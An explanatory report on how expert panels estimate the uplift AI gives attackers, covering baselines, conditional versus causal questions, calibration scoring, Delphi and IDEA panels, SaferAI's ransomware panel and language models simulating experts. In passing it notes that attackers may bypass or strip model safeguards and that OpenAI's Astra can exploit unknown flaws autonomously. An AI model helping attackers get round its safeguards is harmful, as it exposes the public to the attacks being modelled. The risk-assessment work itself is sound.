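# Scoring and weighting experts who estimate AI uplift for unprecedented attacks

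## Uplift estimates and the two ways of weighting experts

Uplift is how much attackers' access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes the chance, number or harm of attacks. AI companies and the officials who oversee them want to know a model's uplift before its release. For the worst attacks they ask experts, because no such attack has happened. The experts' estimates can differ by a factor of ten, a hundred or more, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each expert. One approach gives every expert the same weight. Another first tests the experts on questions whose answers the organisers know, and gives more weight to those who do well.

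### The parts of an estimate

Suppose that no student has ever managed to stop the clock on a university's main tower, and the head porter wants to know how likely it is to happen. The porter guesses that twenty groups try each year, that each has one chance in a thousand of succeeding, and that a repair would cost £5,000. This gives 0.02 successes a year, or one in fifty years, at an expected cost of £100 a year. That is the baseline, the estimate for the world without the AI capability in question. Then the students get an AI system that plans well. The porter now expects thirty groups to try, each with two chances in a thousand, which gives 0.06 successes and an expected cost of £300 a year. The uplift is 0.04 successes a year, or £200 a year. The rate has also tripled, but someone who hears only "three times as likely" may miss that the event is still rare.

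Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the same sum as a formula. For one route to harm, with N attempts a year, a probability P that an attempt succeeds and an average harm h per success:

uplift in expected harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

The subscript 1 marks the world with AI and 0 the baseline, and adding up all the routes gives the total. Keeping the factors separate is useful because two experts can both expect a tripling for different reasons. If one foresees more attempts and the other more skilful ones, their forecasts call for different safeguards.

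The size of the uplift also depends on the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts from attackers who make little or no use of AI. The AI company Anthropic uses a different baseline for its danger threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons. A footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If those models already helped attackers a little, the second baseline yields a smaller uplift than the first from the same facts.

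The porter's second set of guesses depended on the condition that the students' system plans well. Risk assessors try to state such a condition exactly, for instance that a model solves 80 percent of the problems in a published test. An estimate made under such a condition is a conditional estimate, and Murray and colleagues' method consists largely of these. Experts link test scores to the factors of the risk model, and assessors can then use these links to estimate the risk from later models more simply.

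The target question is the one the panel is meant to answer. In this example, it is how many times a year students with such a system would stop the clock. Nobody knows the true value. A calibration question, also called a seed question, comes from the same field, but the organisers know the answer, or soon will, and the experts don't. An example is how many people the porters caught on the roofs last year.

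### Why past attacks are little help

A record with no attacks rules out little besides high rates. If attacks arrive independently and at a steady rate, fifty years without one are enough to reject, at the usual 95 percent level, any rate above about 6 percent a year, but they hardly help distinguish a rate of 1 percent a year from one of 0.01 percent. Murray and colleagues likewise say that the lack of biological weapons attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. Ten more years without an attack would leave the porter almost as unsure as before, because on the porter's own figures such a decade has a probability of 82 percent without the AI system and 55 percent with it.

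The panel wants to know the difference between a year with AI and the same year without it. Only one of the two can be observed, so even a fuller record of incidents would lack half of the comparison. Models also change so fast that incidents from two years ago involved tools that attackers have since replaced.

Estimates of the damage from cybercrime are highly uncertain even though attacks are common. Anterola and colleagues took as their baseline a published estimate of about $500 billion in worldwide damage a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An uplift of a fifth would be small compared with that uncertainty. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's complaint centre in 2024. Anterola and colleagues used their own illustrative assumptions for the remaining quantities, such as success rates and the volume of attacks, and want to replace them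 with estimates from expert panels, incident data and better tests. They found the evidence on biological attacks too thin to support a numerical threshold.

### Who wants the figures, and in what form

Murray and colleagues give several reasons for using numbers despite these difficulties, and the most concrete comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,155 years of continuous flying. A regulator can enforce such a limit only if somebody estimates the failure rate. Numbers also let officials compare AI with better-studied dangers and see where experts disagree. Errors are easier to notice too. If a risk model predicts ten times the damage and the damage stays flat, reviewers know that something in the model needs fixing, whereas almost any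 outcome could fit a forecast of "significantly" more damage.

Some laws already define catastrophic harm in numbers. As Anterola and colleagues summarise them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern risks that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. These thresholds don't set an acceptable probability for such a catastrophe.

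In the European Union, the main text is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that makers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from such models. They may choose the format, from a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros to the single word "moderate". The chapter lists expert panels as one possible way to gather information. Signatories must also estimate when their models will reach the next tier of risk, and may use probability distributions and pooled forecasts to do so. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a news item from a civil-society project on digital policy, reports that the code's signatories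 have discussed combining their forecasts into one view for the industry.

One clause of the code almost addresses expert track records. Signatories must add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the European Commission text lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the uncertainties the margin should cover. A company that took this seriously would need to know how accurate its assessors had been before, but the code includes no method for finding out and no guidance on what to do about an assessor with a poor record.

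The EU can now enforce these commitments to some extent. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from model makers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, although the companies still partly set the criteria for what counts as safe (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The information it receives may be hard to use. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* criticizes companies' biological risk evaluations as hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

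The companies' frameworks focus mostly on what a model can do, and much less on how many attacks would follow. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to obtain and use certain weapons, but it gives no figure for "significantly". The company also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and give an overall assessment. Anthropic (2026) says on its page of policy updates that these reports "quantify risk", but the policy's list of required contents sets no numerical format. In a February 2026 entry on the same page, the company wrote that ruling out a different threshold, for models that automate AI research, took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

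Google DeepMind comes closest to requiring an uplift estimate. The September 2025 version of its framework, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, has a cyber threshold that applies when a model gives enough uplift "for additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The threshold doesn't specify a number for that harm. OpenAI's threshold depends instead on what a model can do. In *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model can meet that description however many extra attacks it leads to, even if there are none. OpenAI's framework may change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety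 rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way.

As of late 2026, the European code calls for estimates of risk, which can be numerical but don't have to be. Companies can choose their method, provided it is at least state of the art. Assessors are left to argue whether that standard should mean weighting the experts on a panel equally or by their scores.

### How an expert states uncertainty

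An expert who answers "thirty groups a year" has left out how sure they are. Organisers therefore often ask for three numbers. Suppose the expert gives 10 as the 5th percentile, 30 as the 50th and 90 as the 95th. The expert is then claiming a one-in-twenty chance that the true number lies below 10, an even chance that it lies below 30, and a one-in-twenty chance that it lies above 90. The range from 10 to 90 is a 90 percent interval. (Some panels ask for slightly different points; Murray and colleagues use the single most likely value and an interval around it.)

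A single answer can't show whether such claims are any good, since a true value of 95 might be bad luck, but answers to many questions can. An expert is well calibrated if the true values fall into the stated ranges about as often as the stated probabilities imply. With twenty questions, that means roughly one true value below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and 50th, nine between the 50th and 95th, and one above the 95th. If eight of the twenty fall outside an expert's 90 percent intervals, the expert was far too confident.

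Experts are often poorly calibrated. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, looked at 33 applications of performance scoring between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, the method's term for well calibrated.

To be useful, an expert must be informative as well as calibrated. Informativeness is the degree to which an expert concentrates probability on a narrow range. A weather forecaster could give the same three temperatures every day: the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the town's whole annual record. In an ordinary year this forecaster would be almost perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide whether to take a coat. Uplift panels have a worse version of this problem. An expert who puts the yearly chance of some attack between one in a million and one in ten may be describing their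 ignorance honestly, but an official whose limit is one in a thousand cannot act on that estimate. Narrow intervals are easy to produce but worthless if the truth keeps falling outside them, so a good score has to reward both calibration and informativeness.

### Equal weights and performance weights

In a Delphi panel, experts make separate estimates, see one another's answers and reasons, and estimate again. In the version discussed here, the organisers then average the final answers with equal weight. Murray and colleagues use a modified Delphi called the IDEA protocol, whose steps are investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. One advantage of equal weighting is that the organisers don't need to write test questions or rank the experts. Discussion can also help when two experts have read the question differently, or when one knows a fact that the others lack. The weakness is that an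 expert with a history of wild overconfidence still affects the average as much as anyone else.

Performance weighting goes back to Roger Cooke, and his classical model is its best-known form. Experts answer the target questions and a set of calibration questions in the same format. The organisers score each expert's calibration and informativeness on the calibration questions, then turn the scores into weights for the target questions. Colson and Cooke report that, across the 33 applications, the performance-weighted combination was generally more statistically accurate and more informative than the equal-weight one. This record is substantial, although Cooke helped compile it and invented the method.

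The choice of weighting can change the result substantially. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of an attack at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. Equal weights give an average of 3.7 percent. If the scores assign 70 percent of the weight to the lowest estimate, 25 percent to the middle one and 5 percent to the highest, the average falls to about 0.8 percent. Reversing those weights raises it to about 7.3 percent. Small panels are especially sensitive to the weighting, and panels on AI threats may well be small because few people know both AI and a particular kind of attack. Murray and colleagues found the shortage serious enough to try language models as extra estimators.

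Experts can be scored only on questions with known answers, and the target question has none. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that people turn to expert judgement when other data do not exist, which also makes the judgement hard to check. Their own comparison of the two kinds of weights has the same limit, because accuracy can be measured only where the answer is known. An expert might predict test scores and laboratory results very well and still have no special insight into how many people will attempt an attack, or how often they will give up. Giving that expert a heavy weight means assuming that skill at the first kind of question carries over to the second. Equal weights also rest on an assumption, that the differences in measured skill are too small, or too loosely connected with the target question, to be worth using.

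## Writing an uplift question that can be answered and scored

Answers to "How much does AI help attackers?" can't be scored, because one expert may picture a teenager with a chatbot and another a well-funded gang with its own copy of a model. Their estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand without either being wrong. Before comparing experts, organisers must therefore specify five details: who is attacking, what AI the attackers can use, what period the question covers, what counts as success, and what scenario to compare against.

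*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, shows how narrow the definitions need to be. It defines the attackers as "lone wolves", meaning one to five people whom no state or terrorist organisation directs, and success as an epidemic that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. These definitions are precise enough for scoring, but experts who estimated the risk of an attack in 2028 might have to wait until 2031 for the death toll, and investigators would still have to show that the outbreak was deliberate.

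An uplift question also needs to specify the attacker's access to the model. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a pilot panel on one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group creates and deploys malicious software. They told the experts to assume that the group could use the model in any way it liked. They left out the separate factor of whether the group could gain such use, for instance by bypassing the model's safeguards. Otherwise, experts who agreed about how much the model helps would give different answers if they disagreed about whether the safeguards work. Anterola and colleagues account for access with a multiplier, set at 1 for a model open to the public through a programming interface. It is lower for a model restricted to vetted customers and can exceed 1 for a model that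 anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards.

If the question depends on a test result, the experts also need to know what counts as passing. In the method Murray and colleagues propose, the organisers name the hardest task that an imagined model can solve. This means the model succeeds more than nine times in ten on that task and on easier ones, and mostly fails on harder ones.

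The comparison world is the easiest detail to leave vague. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe a world in which attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak for the easiest test task, but most of their baseline statistics come from the previous two or three years. If companies have changed their defences since then, those changes account for part of the difference between those years and a year with AI.

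### Conditional and causal estimates

Suppose the head porter asks how likely students are to stop the clock in 2028 if an AI system passes a hard planning test by the end of 2027. An expert who imagines that world will probably imagine other changes besides the AI system. For example, the same technical progress may have made drones cheap, and drones help students reach a clock whether or not they have AI.

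Say a drone boom is as likely as not. In a boom, the chance that a system passes the test is 80 percent, and otherwise it is 20 percent. With drones about, students have a 5 percent chance of stopping the clock without the AI system and 6 percent with it. Without drones, the figures are 1 and 2 percent. Access to the system therefore adds one percentage point in either case. But a passed test also makes a drone boom more likely, so the two conditional estimates are:

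if a system passes: 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 2% = 5.2%

if no system passes: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%

They differ by 3.4 points, but the AI system causes only one point of that difference. If an official treated the whole difference as uplift and banned the system, the risk from the drones would remain.

The conditional estimate can also understate how much the system helps. If the college doubles its patrols in any year when such a system comes out, the estimate may hardly change even though the system helps the students a good deal.

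In symbols, let T mean that a system passes the test. Y₁ is a stopped clock when students can use such a system, and Y₀ is a stopped clock when they can't. Then:

difference between conditional estimates = P(Y₁ | T) − P(Y₀ | not T)

uplift = P(Y₁ | T) − P(Y₀ | T)

For the uplift, both terms describe the same world, the one in which a system passes. Two questions, asked one after the other, can get at them:

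1. "Suppose that by 31 December 2027 an AI system that passes test T is open to the public. What is the probability that students stop the clock at least once in 2028?"
2. "Now keep everything else about that world, including the drones, the patrols and the porters' own software. Suppose only that no student can use any system that passes T during 2028. What is the probability now?"

In the example, the answers are 5.2 and 4.2 percent, and subtracting them gives the correct uplift of one percentage point. The second question removes every system that passes, because students who lost one company's system would switch to a rival's. A company that wants to know what its own release adds should remove only its own system, and will usually get a smaller figure. The second question also leaves the extra patrols in place. An official who wants the net effect, including the college's reaction to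 students having AI, would let the patrols change too.

Published figures are often conditional estimates. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 survey, the median expert estimated the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if models reached several capabilities. Readers can't tell from those two numbers how much of the increase the experts attributed to attackers using the models.

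Organisers can score the first of the porter's questions in 2029, provided a system has passed the test, but they can never score the second because it depends on a version of 2028 that won't have happened. Incident statistics can't supply the answer because, as Murray and colleagues point out, models and attack figures change at the same time. An uplift trial avoids this problem on a small scale by giving AI to some participants and not to others, so that their results can be compared. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions for such trials in advance. But a trial can test only part of an attack, so a causal question is easiest to score when it concerns one part.

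### The whole risk or its parts

An expert who gives a single figure for expected harm has to estimate the number of attackers, their persistence, their skill and the damage all at once. If organisers ask for each estimate separately, they can check some of the answers.

| Part | Clock-tower question | Possible check for real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | How many groups will try? | Police and intelligence files, which miss many people |
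| Attempts | How often will each group try? | Attack counts from security firms, for cybercrime |
| Success | What is the chance that one attempt works? | Uplift trials, for some steps |
| Harm | What will a repair cost? | Losses from past attacks, or deaths in natural epidemics |

The drawback is that errors multiply. Take as the truth the porter's original figures for the world with AI: thirty groups, one attempt each, two chances in a thousand and £5,000 a repair. They gave an uplift of £200 a year over the baseline of £100. Now suppose an expert knows the baseline exactly but sets each of the four factors for the AI world a fifth too high:

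36 × 1.2 × 0.0024 × £6,000 = £622

If an expert sets all four factors a fifth too high, the estimated uplift is £522, more than two and a half times the true £200. If the expert sets all four a fifth too low, the cost with AI comes out at £123 and the uplift at only £23, about a ninth of the true figure. Hardly anyone would notice an error of that size in a single factor. The error in the uplift is much smaller if the factors err in different directions. With two a fifth too high and two a fifth too low, the estimate is £176. But an expert who is generally impressed by AI is likely to err upwards on all four.

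Splitting further causes other problems, which Murray and colleagues describe. A security specialist may know how often state hackers break into a certain kind of network without being able to list every way they do it. If the organisers ask about particular routes instead, they can't use that knowledge, and their estimate omits any route they forgot. Experts may also imagine different routes for different steps, so the combined estimate describes an attack that could never happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting where data exist on the outcome of a step but not on how attackers achieve it.

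The parts also depend on one another. If an attack has two steps and 10 percent of people can manage each, multiplication gives a 1 percent chance of managing both. But people who get through a difficult first step are probably more capable than average. If half of them manage the next step, the true chance is 5 percent. The question should therefore ask for the chance of each step given success in the earlier ones. The number of attackers may also depend on the chance of success, since people are more willing to try something that is likely to work. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves this link out.

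Organisers can ask for both an overall estimate and estimates of the factors behind it. Righetti asked reviewers for a range for each factor, showed them the estimate the factors implied when combined, and then let them give a different final estimate if they wished.

### From a trial result to the risk of an epidemic

Righetti's own model starts from a result that a trial could produce. Righetti supposes that AI enables an extra 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory, and that it also helps people with such degrees write attack plans that a panel of judges finds satisfactory. Righetti estimates six factors, some separately for biology PhDs with laboratory training, people with those bachelor's degrees, and everyone else with enough money to try.

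| Factor (PhDs / bachelors / others) | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | unchanged |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% |
| Would overcome the practical obstacles | about 65% / 26% / 26% | unchanged |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 |
| Attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
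| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| **Annual chance of an epidemic** | **0.15%** | **1.05%** |
| **Expected deaths a year** | **2,000** | **14,000** |

The 90 percent intervals are wide, from 0.02 to 1.4 percent a year for the baseline and from 0.15 to 13 percent with AI. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate forecasting records, reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1 percent for the baseline and 0.6 percent with AI. They had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and figures, which Righetti acknowledges may have anchored them, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

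Multiplying the central values by hand gives roughly the published probabilities and shows where the increase comes from. If AI changes only the bachelors' success rate in the laboratory, which is what the trial would measure, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent to about 0.5 percent, roughly a third of the full increase. The rest depends on Righetti's judgement that AI would also double the PhDs' success rate, multiply that of the remaining group by ten, and make people outside the PhD group twice as willing to try. Without the change in willingness, nearly half of the full increase disappears.

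A laboratory trial can't measure how many more people would attempt an attack if it became likelier to work, though some increase is reasonable to expect. Righetti considers the evidence weakest on people's willingness to attempt such an attack and on whether the viruses they could make would spread. A count of past plotters who might have chosen an epidemic weapon suggests about 0.01 attempts a year per million people with a science degree, while a comparison with assassination attempts on US presidents suggests 0.1. Forecasters' answers for the same group ranged from 0.01 to 100. A tenfold error in willingness across all groups changes the estimated risk about tenfold, however well the trial measures laboratory skill.

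The trial result also needs adjusting before it is used in the model. Righetti uses the ten percentage points unchanged, although the trial would last three months. Righetti estimates that only about a third of attackers who put in one month of effort would continue for three. Trial participants who stay to the end may therefore gain more from AI than the typical attacker would.

### When to ask for a ratio

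The pilot panel told its experts that the criminal group had a baseline 25 percent chance of success without AI and asked for the probability with AI. Murray and colleagues report answers of 30 to 35 percent for the models of early 2025 and 40 to 65 percent for a model that could solve the whole test. Asking for the probability directly works well here because the baseline is high. An expert who thought in multiples might say "five times as likely", which would imply an impossible probability of 125 percent.

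A ratio is better than a direct estimate when the baseline is tiny or disputed. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an attack at 0.01 percent and another at 1 percent, and both think AI would triple it. Their direct estimates would be 0.03 and 3 percent, a hundredfold difference that hides their agreement about AI. A ratio also suits a laboratory scientist who can judge how much AI helps a beginner but has no idea how many people want to carry out an attack. Officials still need a baseline to turn the ratio into a risk, and ratios are awkward to average across experts. If the baseline is zero, the ratio is undefined, so the organisers have to ask for the risk directly.

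Experts also need to know which quantity the ratio measures. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift in laboratory skill, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. An expert who confused the two quantities could give an answer two and a half times too large even if they judged AI's effects correctly.

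### Signs of a bad question

Some problems show up only in the answers. An estimate below the stated baseline is an obvious warning. In the SaferAI cyber panel, one expert's estimate was a third of the baseline, and Murray and colleagues suspected that the expert had ignored it. The expert may instead have thought that AI gives attackers bad advice, or that the baseline was too high. Organisers should ask which explanation is right, and give experts a place to record their own baseline. Experts sometimes catch a wrong baseline. When Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, the reviewer objected to all three, though this tested only one person.

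Answers should also not fall as the imagined model gets better, provided the better model can do everything the weaker one can and the rest of the world stays the same. Flat answers are harder to interpret. Another expert on the cyber panel gave the same estimate for one factor at every capability level, which could reflect carelessness or a considered view that something other than AI limits the attackers. Rising answers don't prove understanding either, since experts who see all the levels side by side may simply feel that the numbers should go up.

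The most damaging problem is that experts read the condition differently. In Righetti's survey data, some participants who were almost certain that a known virus could start an epidemic cited the strains behind past pandemics, which wouldn't necessarily cause a new one today. Others seemed unsure whether to allow for public health measures. The pilot study excluded two experts' answers after conversations confirmed that they had misunderstood the question. For the very high estimates of willingness, Righetti inferred a possible misreading only from the size of the numbers. Dropping an expert on that basis in effect gives them a weight of zero, and may discard a real disagreement. It is safer to ask a few experts to restate the question in their own words before the panel starts, before anyone knows whose answers will look strange.

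## Running an equal-weight Delphi panel

The Delphi method started with a question about an attack that had never happened. In the early 1950s Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* reports that the four economists and three technical specialists first gave anonymous answers between 50 and 5,000, and that after further rounds of questionnaires their answers ranged from 167 to 360. The highest answer fell from a hundred times the lowest to about twice the lowest, but no such attack has happened, so nobody has found out whether the true number was in that range.

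*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the aim as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts, through repeated questionnaires with controlled feedback in between. Helmer's *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a four-round process in which experts whose answers fall outside the middle half of the group's are invited to defend or reconsider them. It also lists unequal weights as a possible refinement, so equal weighting is the organisers' choice rather than part of the definition of Delphi.

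### What feedback can and can't correct

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes how ordinary meetings distort group estimates. The people who talk most have the most influence, even though how much someone talks has little to do with how much they know. Much of the conversation serves the interests of the people in the room, and members give in to the majority. In a Delphi panel, experts instead answer a questionnaire anonymously, and the organisers pass on only a summary of the answers.

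In 1968 Dalkey compared face-to-face discussion with anonymous feedback, using students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and some 350 almanac questions. More often than not, discussion made the groups' answers less accurate and anonymous feedback made them more accurate. How far students changed their answers depended on their distance from both the group's median and the truth. Feedback is useful because of the link with the truth. If students who half remember the right figure keep their answers while those who are guessing change theirs, the median improves. Nobody can half remember the yearly number of attacks with a future AI system, so on such a question experts may move only because of their distance from the median, and the panel would then agree on a figure near its initial median.

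Agreement is easy to get. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported a marked convergence in most cases, with the spread shrinking from round to round. Suppose five porters estimate that 20, 25, 30, 35 and 200 groups try to stop the clock each year. Under Helmer's rule, the porter who said 200 has to write a defence, which is more work than moving to 40. If that porter moves and is the only one who works nights, the panel loses its best evidence. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, also published by RAND, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and had no scientific validation. Some later designs answer part of this criticism by no longer aiming for consensus.

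### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol, one of these designs, grew out of the Australian government's requests for better biosecurity advice. Researchers later tested the whole procedure in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency began in 2011. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that the discussion is for clarifying wording, sharing evidence and testing arguments, and that experts can continue to disagree.

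They recommend ten to twenty experts with varied backgrounds, and an opening meeting to explain the questions. The experts then investigate on their own for about two weeks, and may consult anyone except one another. For each quantity they answer four questions in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible number of groups that will try to stop the clock next year?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
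3. What is your best guess?
4. How sure are you, from 50 to 100 percent, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

The bounds come first because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Hemming and colleagues also cite evidence that experts are less overconfident when they choose their own level of confidence. But one expert's range may then stand for 60 percent confidence and another's for 95, so the analyst rescales them all to the same level. With a best guess B, lowest L, highest U, stated confidence C and target level S:

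new lower bound = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper bound = B + (U − B) × S/C

An expert who gives a low estimate of 20, a high of 50 and a best guess of 30, with 60 percent confidence, gets a 90 percent interval from 15 to 60. This method is rough because it makes the 90 percent interval only one and a half times as wide as the 60 percent one, when it would be almost twice as wide if the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve. Hemming and colleagues use the rescaled ranges mainly to let experts compare their answers, and they tell experts to correct any range that misstates their view.

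The experts discuss a graph of all the answers, labelled by codename, and a facilitator asks what could make the true value as high or as low as the most extreme answers. Each expert then answers again in private, and the organisers average the experts' lowest, best and highest estimates separately.

A single answer can shift an equal-weight average a great deal. In an example from Hemming and colleagues, a panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef. All but one of the experts gave 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer raised the mean to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, close to the true value of 0.14. The discussion removed an error in this case, but it might just as easily have removed a correct outlier, and with an unprecedented attack nobody can measure the true value afterwards to find out which happened.

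### SaferAI's cyber panel

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published the results of an IDEA panel on AI uplift in cybercrime. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts who had a track record in the field or had joined similar studies, and nine agreed to take part. The panel considered one scenario, in which a criminal group attacks small companies with ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until they pay).

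The experts estimated ten factors in the scenario, such as the number of criminal groups, at each of five levels of AI capability. Each round required 50 estimates, each with four numbers and a written reason, so every expert gave 400 numbers over the two rounds. Superforecasters led an online workshop between the rounds. Hemming and colleagues advise against more than 15 to 20 questions in a day, so SaferAI let the experts work in their own time. A single risk model of this kind can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

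SaferAI departed from the guide in one respect, by giving its experts the baselines from the start. Hemming and colleagues suggest holding back background data until after the first round, so that experts don't anchor on it. SaferAI's experts could hardly have estimated uplift without the baselines, but seeing them made their first answers less independent.

Murray and colleagues combined the answers with a computer simulation. Each run picked one of the nine experts at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculated the total harm. Each expert was equally likely to be picked, so over many runs they had equal weight. Drawing all the factors from the same expert matters because mixing experts can change the result. Suppose an enthusiast thinks AI doubles each of four factors and a sceptic thinks it changes none. The enthusiast expects 16 times the baseline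 harm and the sceptic expects no change, so the average is 8.5 times. Mixing their factors at random would give an average of only about 5 times, mostly from combinations that neither of them believes in.

The experts differed greatly in how they handled uncertainty. Murray and colleagues reasoned that experts should give wider ranges when their best guesses are far from the group's mean, since disagreeing with eight colleagues is a reason for doubt. For each expert, they correlated the width of the ranges with the distance of the best guesses from the mean. The correlations ran from 0.08, almost no relation, to 0.8, a strong one, and averaged 0.38.

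A low correlation suggests that the expert was about as sure of eccentric answers as of mainstream ones. The expert may still be right, because someone who knows more than the others has good reason to be confident in answers far from the mean. The correlations may also be too high if the calculation pooled dollar answers with probabilities, because dollar answers are large numbers and so tend to have both wide ranges and large distances from the mean.

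Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100 percent, while the number of attackers has no such ceiling. The combined estimate of total harm was so skewed that more than three-quarters of the simulated values fell below the mean, which is the figure an official would probably quote.

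Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates the total risk when harm has a fat tail, meaning that rare disasters account for much of the average. They asked experts for their uncertainty about average harm, and people find it hard to allow for extreme events when they answer such a question. Suppose 499 clock repairs in 500 cost £5,000, and one costs £10 million because the clock tower collapses. The average is nearly £25,000. An expert who thinks only of ordinary repairs and answers "£3,000 to £8,000" has missed about four-fifths of the average harm. The curves that SaferAI fitted to quantities also have a fixed maximum, so they give no probability to anything worse. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme cases separately and advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

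### Language models as panel members

For SaferAI's eight other scenarios, Murray and colleagues simulated experts by prompting the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists. They could compare the simulated answers with human ones on the ransomware scenario. The simulated probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but the simulated quantities were often lower, by up to 70 percent. The resulting increase in total risk was much smaller, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The human experts' estimates became more heavy-tailed as the imagined AI improved, while the simulated ones showed no clear pattern.

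Ranges that are too narrow can make an increase in risk look like a decrease. In two of the other scenarios, estimated expected harm was lower with 2025 AI than with no AI. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But they had also replaced the baseline's wide, lopsided ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which can lower the mean even if the best guess stays the same.

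In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of security tasks and had the panel estimate it from other agents' results. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average. Using the mean of the other agents' results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The simulated experts were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true rate only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the set of tasks.

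Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with human ones. Two human panels in SaferAI's earlier pilot study had differed by 16.6 points on average, and GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one of them. Because the human panels disagreed so much, a match with one of them is weak evidence of accuracy.

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated panels again did well on probabilities but diverged on counts. Their answers on the size of the ransom were too low because most of the simulated experts multiplied the amount victims pay ($550,000) by the share who pay (30 percent). The briefing gave both figures, but the question was only about the amount. This mistake makes an answer 70 percent too low, which matches the largest gap in SaferAI's comparison, though that may be a coincidence. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6 percent of the human median. Bringing nine people back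 to test the new wording would have been far slower.

In the same experiments, feedback produced agreement without adding much new information. Before feedback, different invented specialists on the same model differed by 2.4 points, and the same specialist on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, specialists on the same model differed by only 0.5 points, while the models still differed by 4.4. Five specialists simulated on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and an organiser who gives each the same weight as a human will overcount that model. Lorenz and Fritz consider the first-round spread and the gap between models better signs of uncertainty than the final spread.

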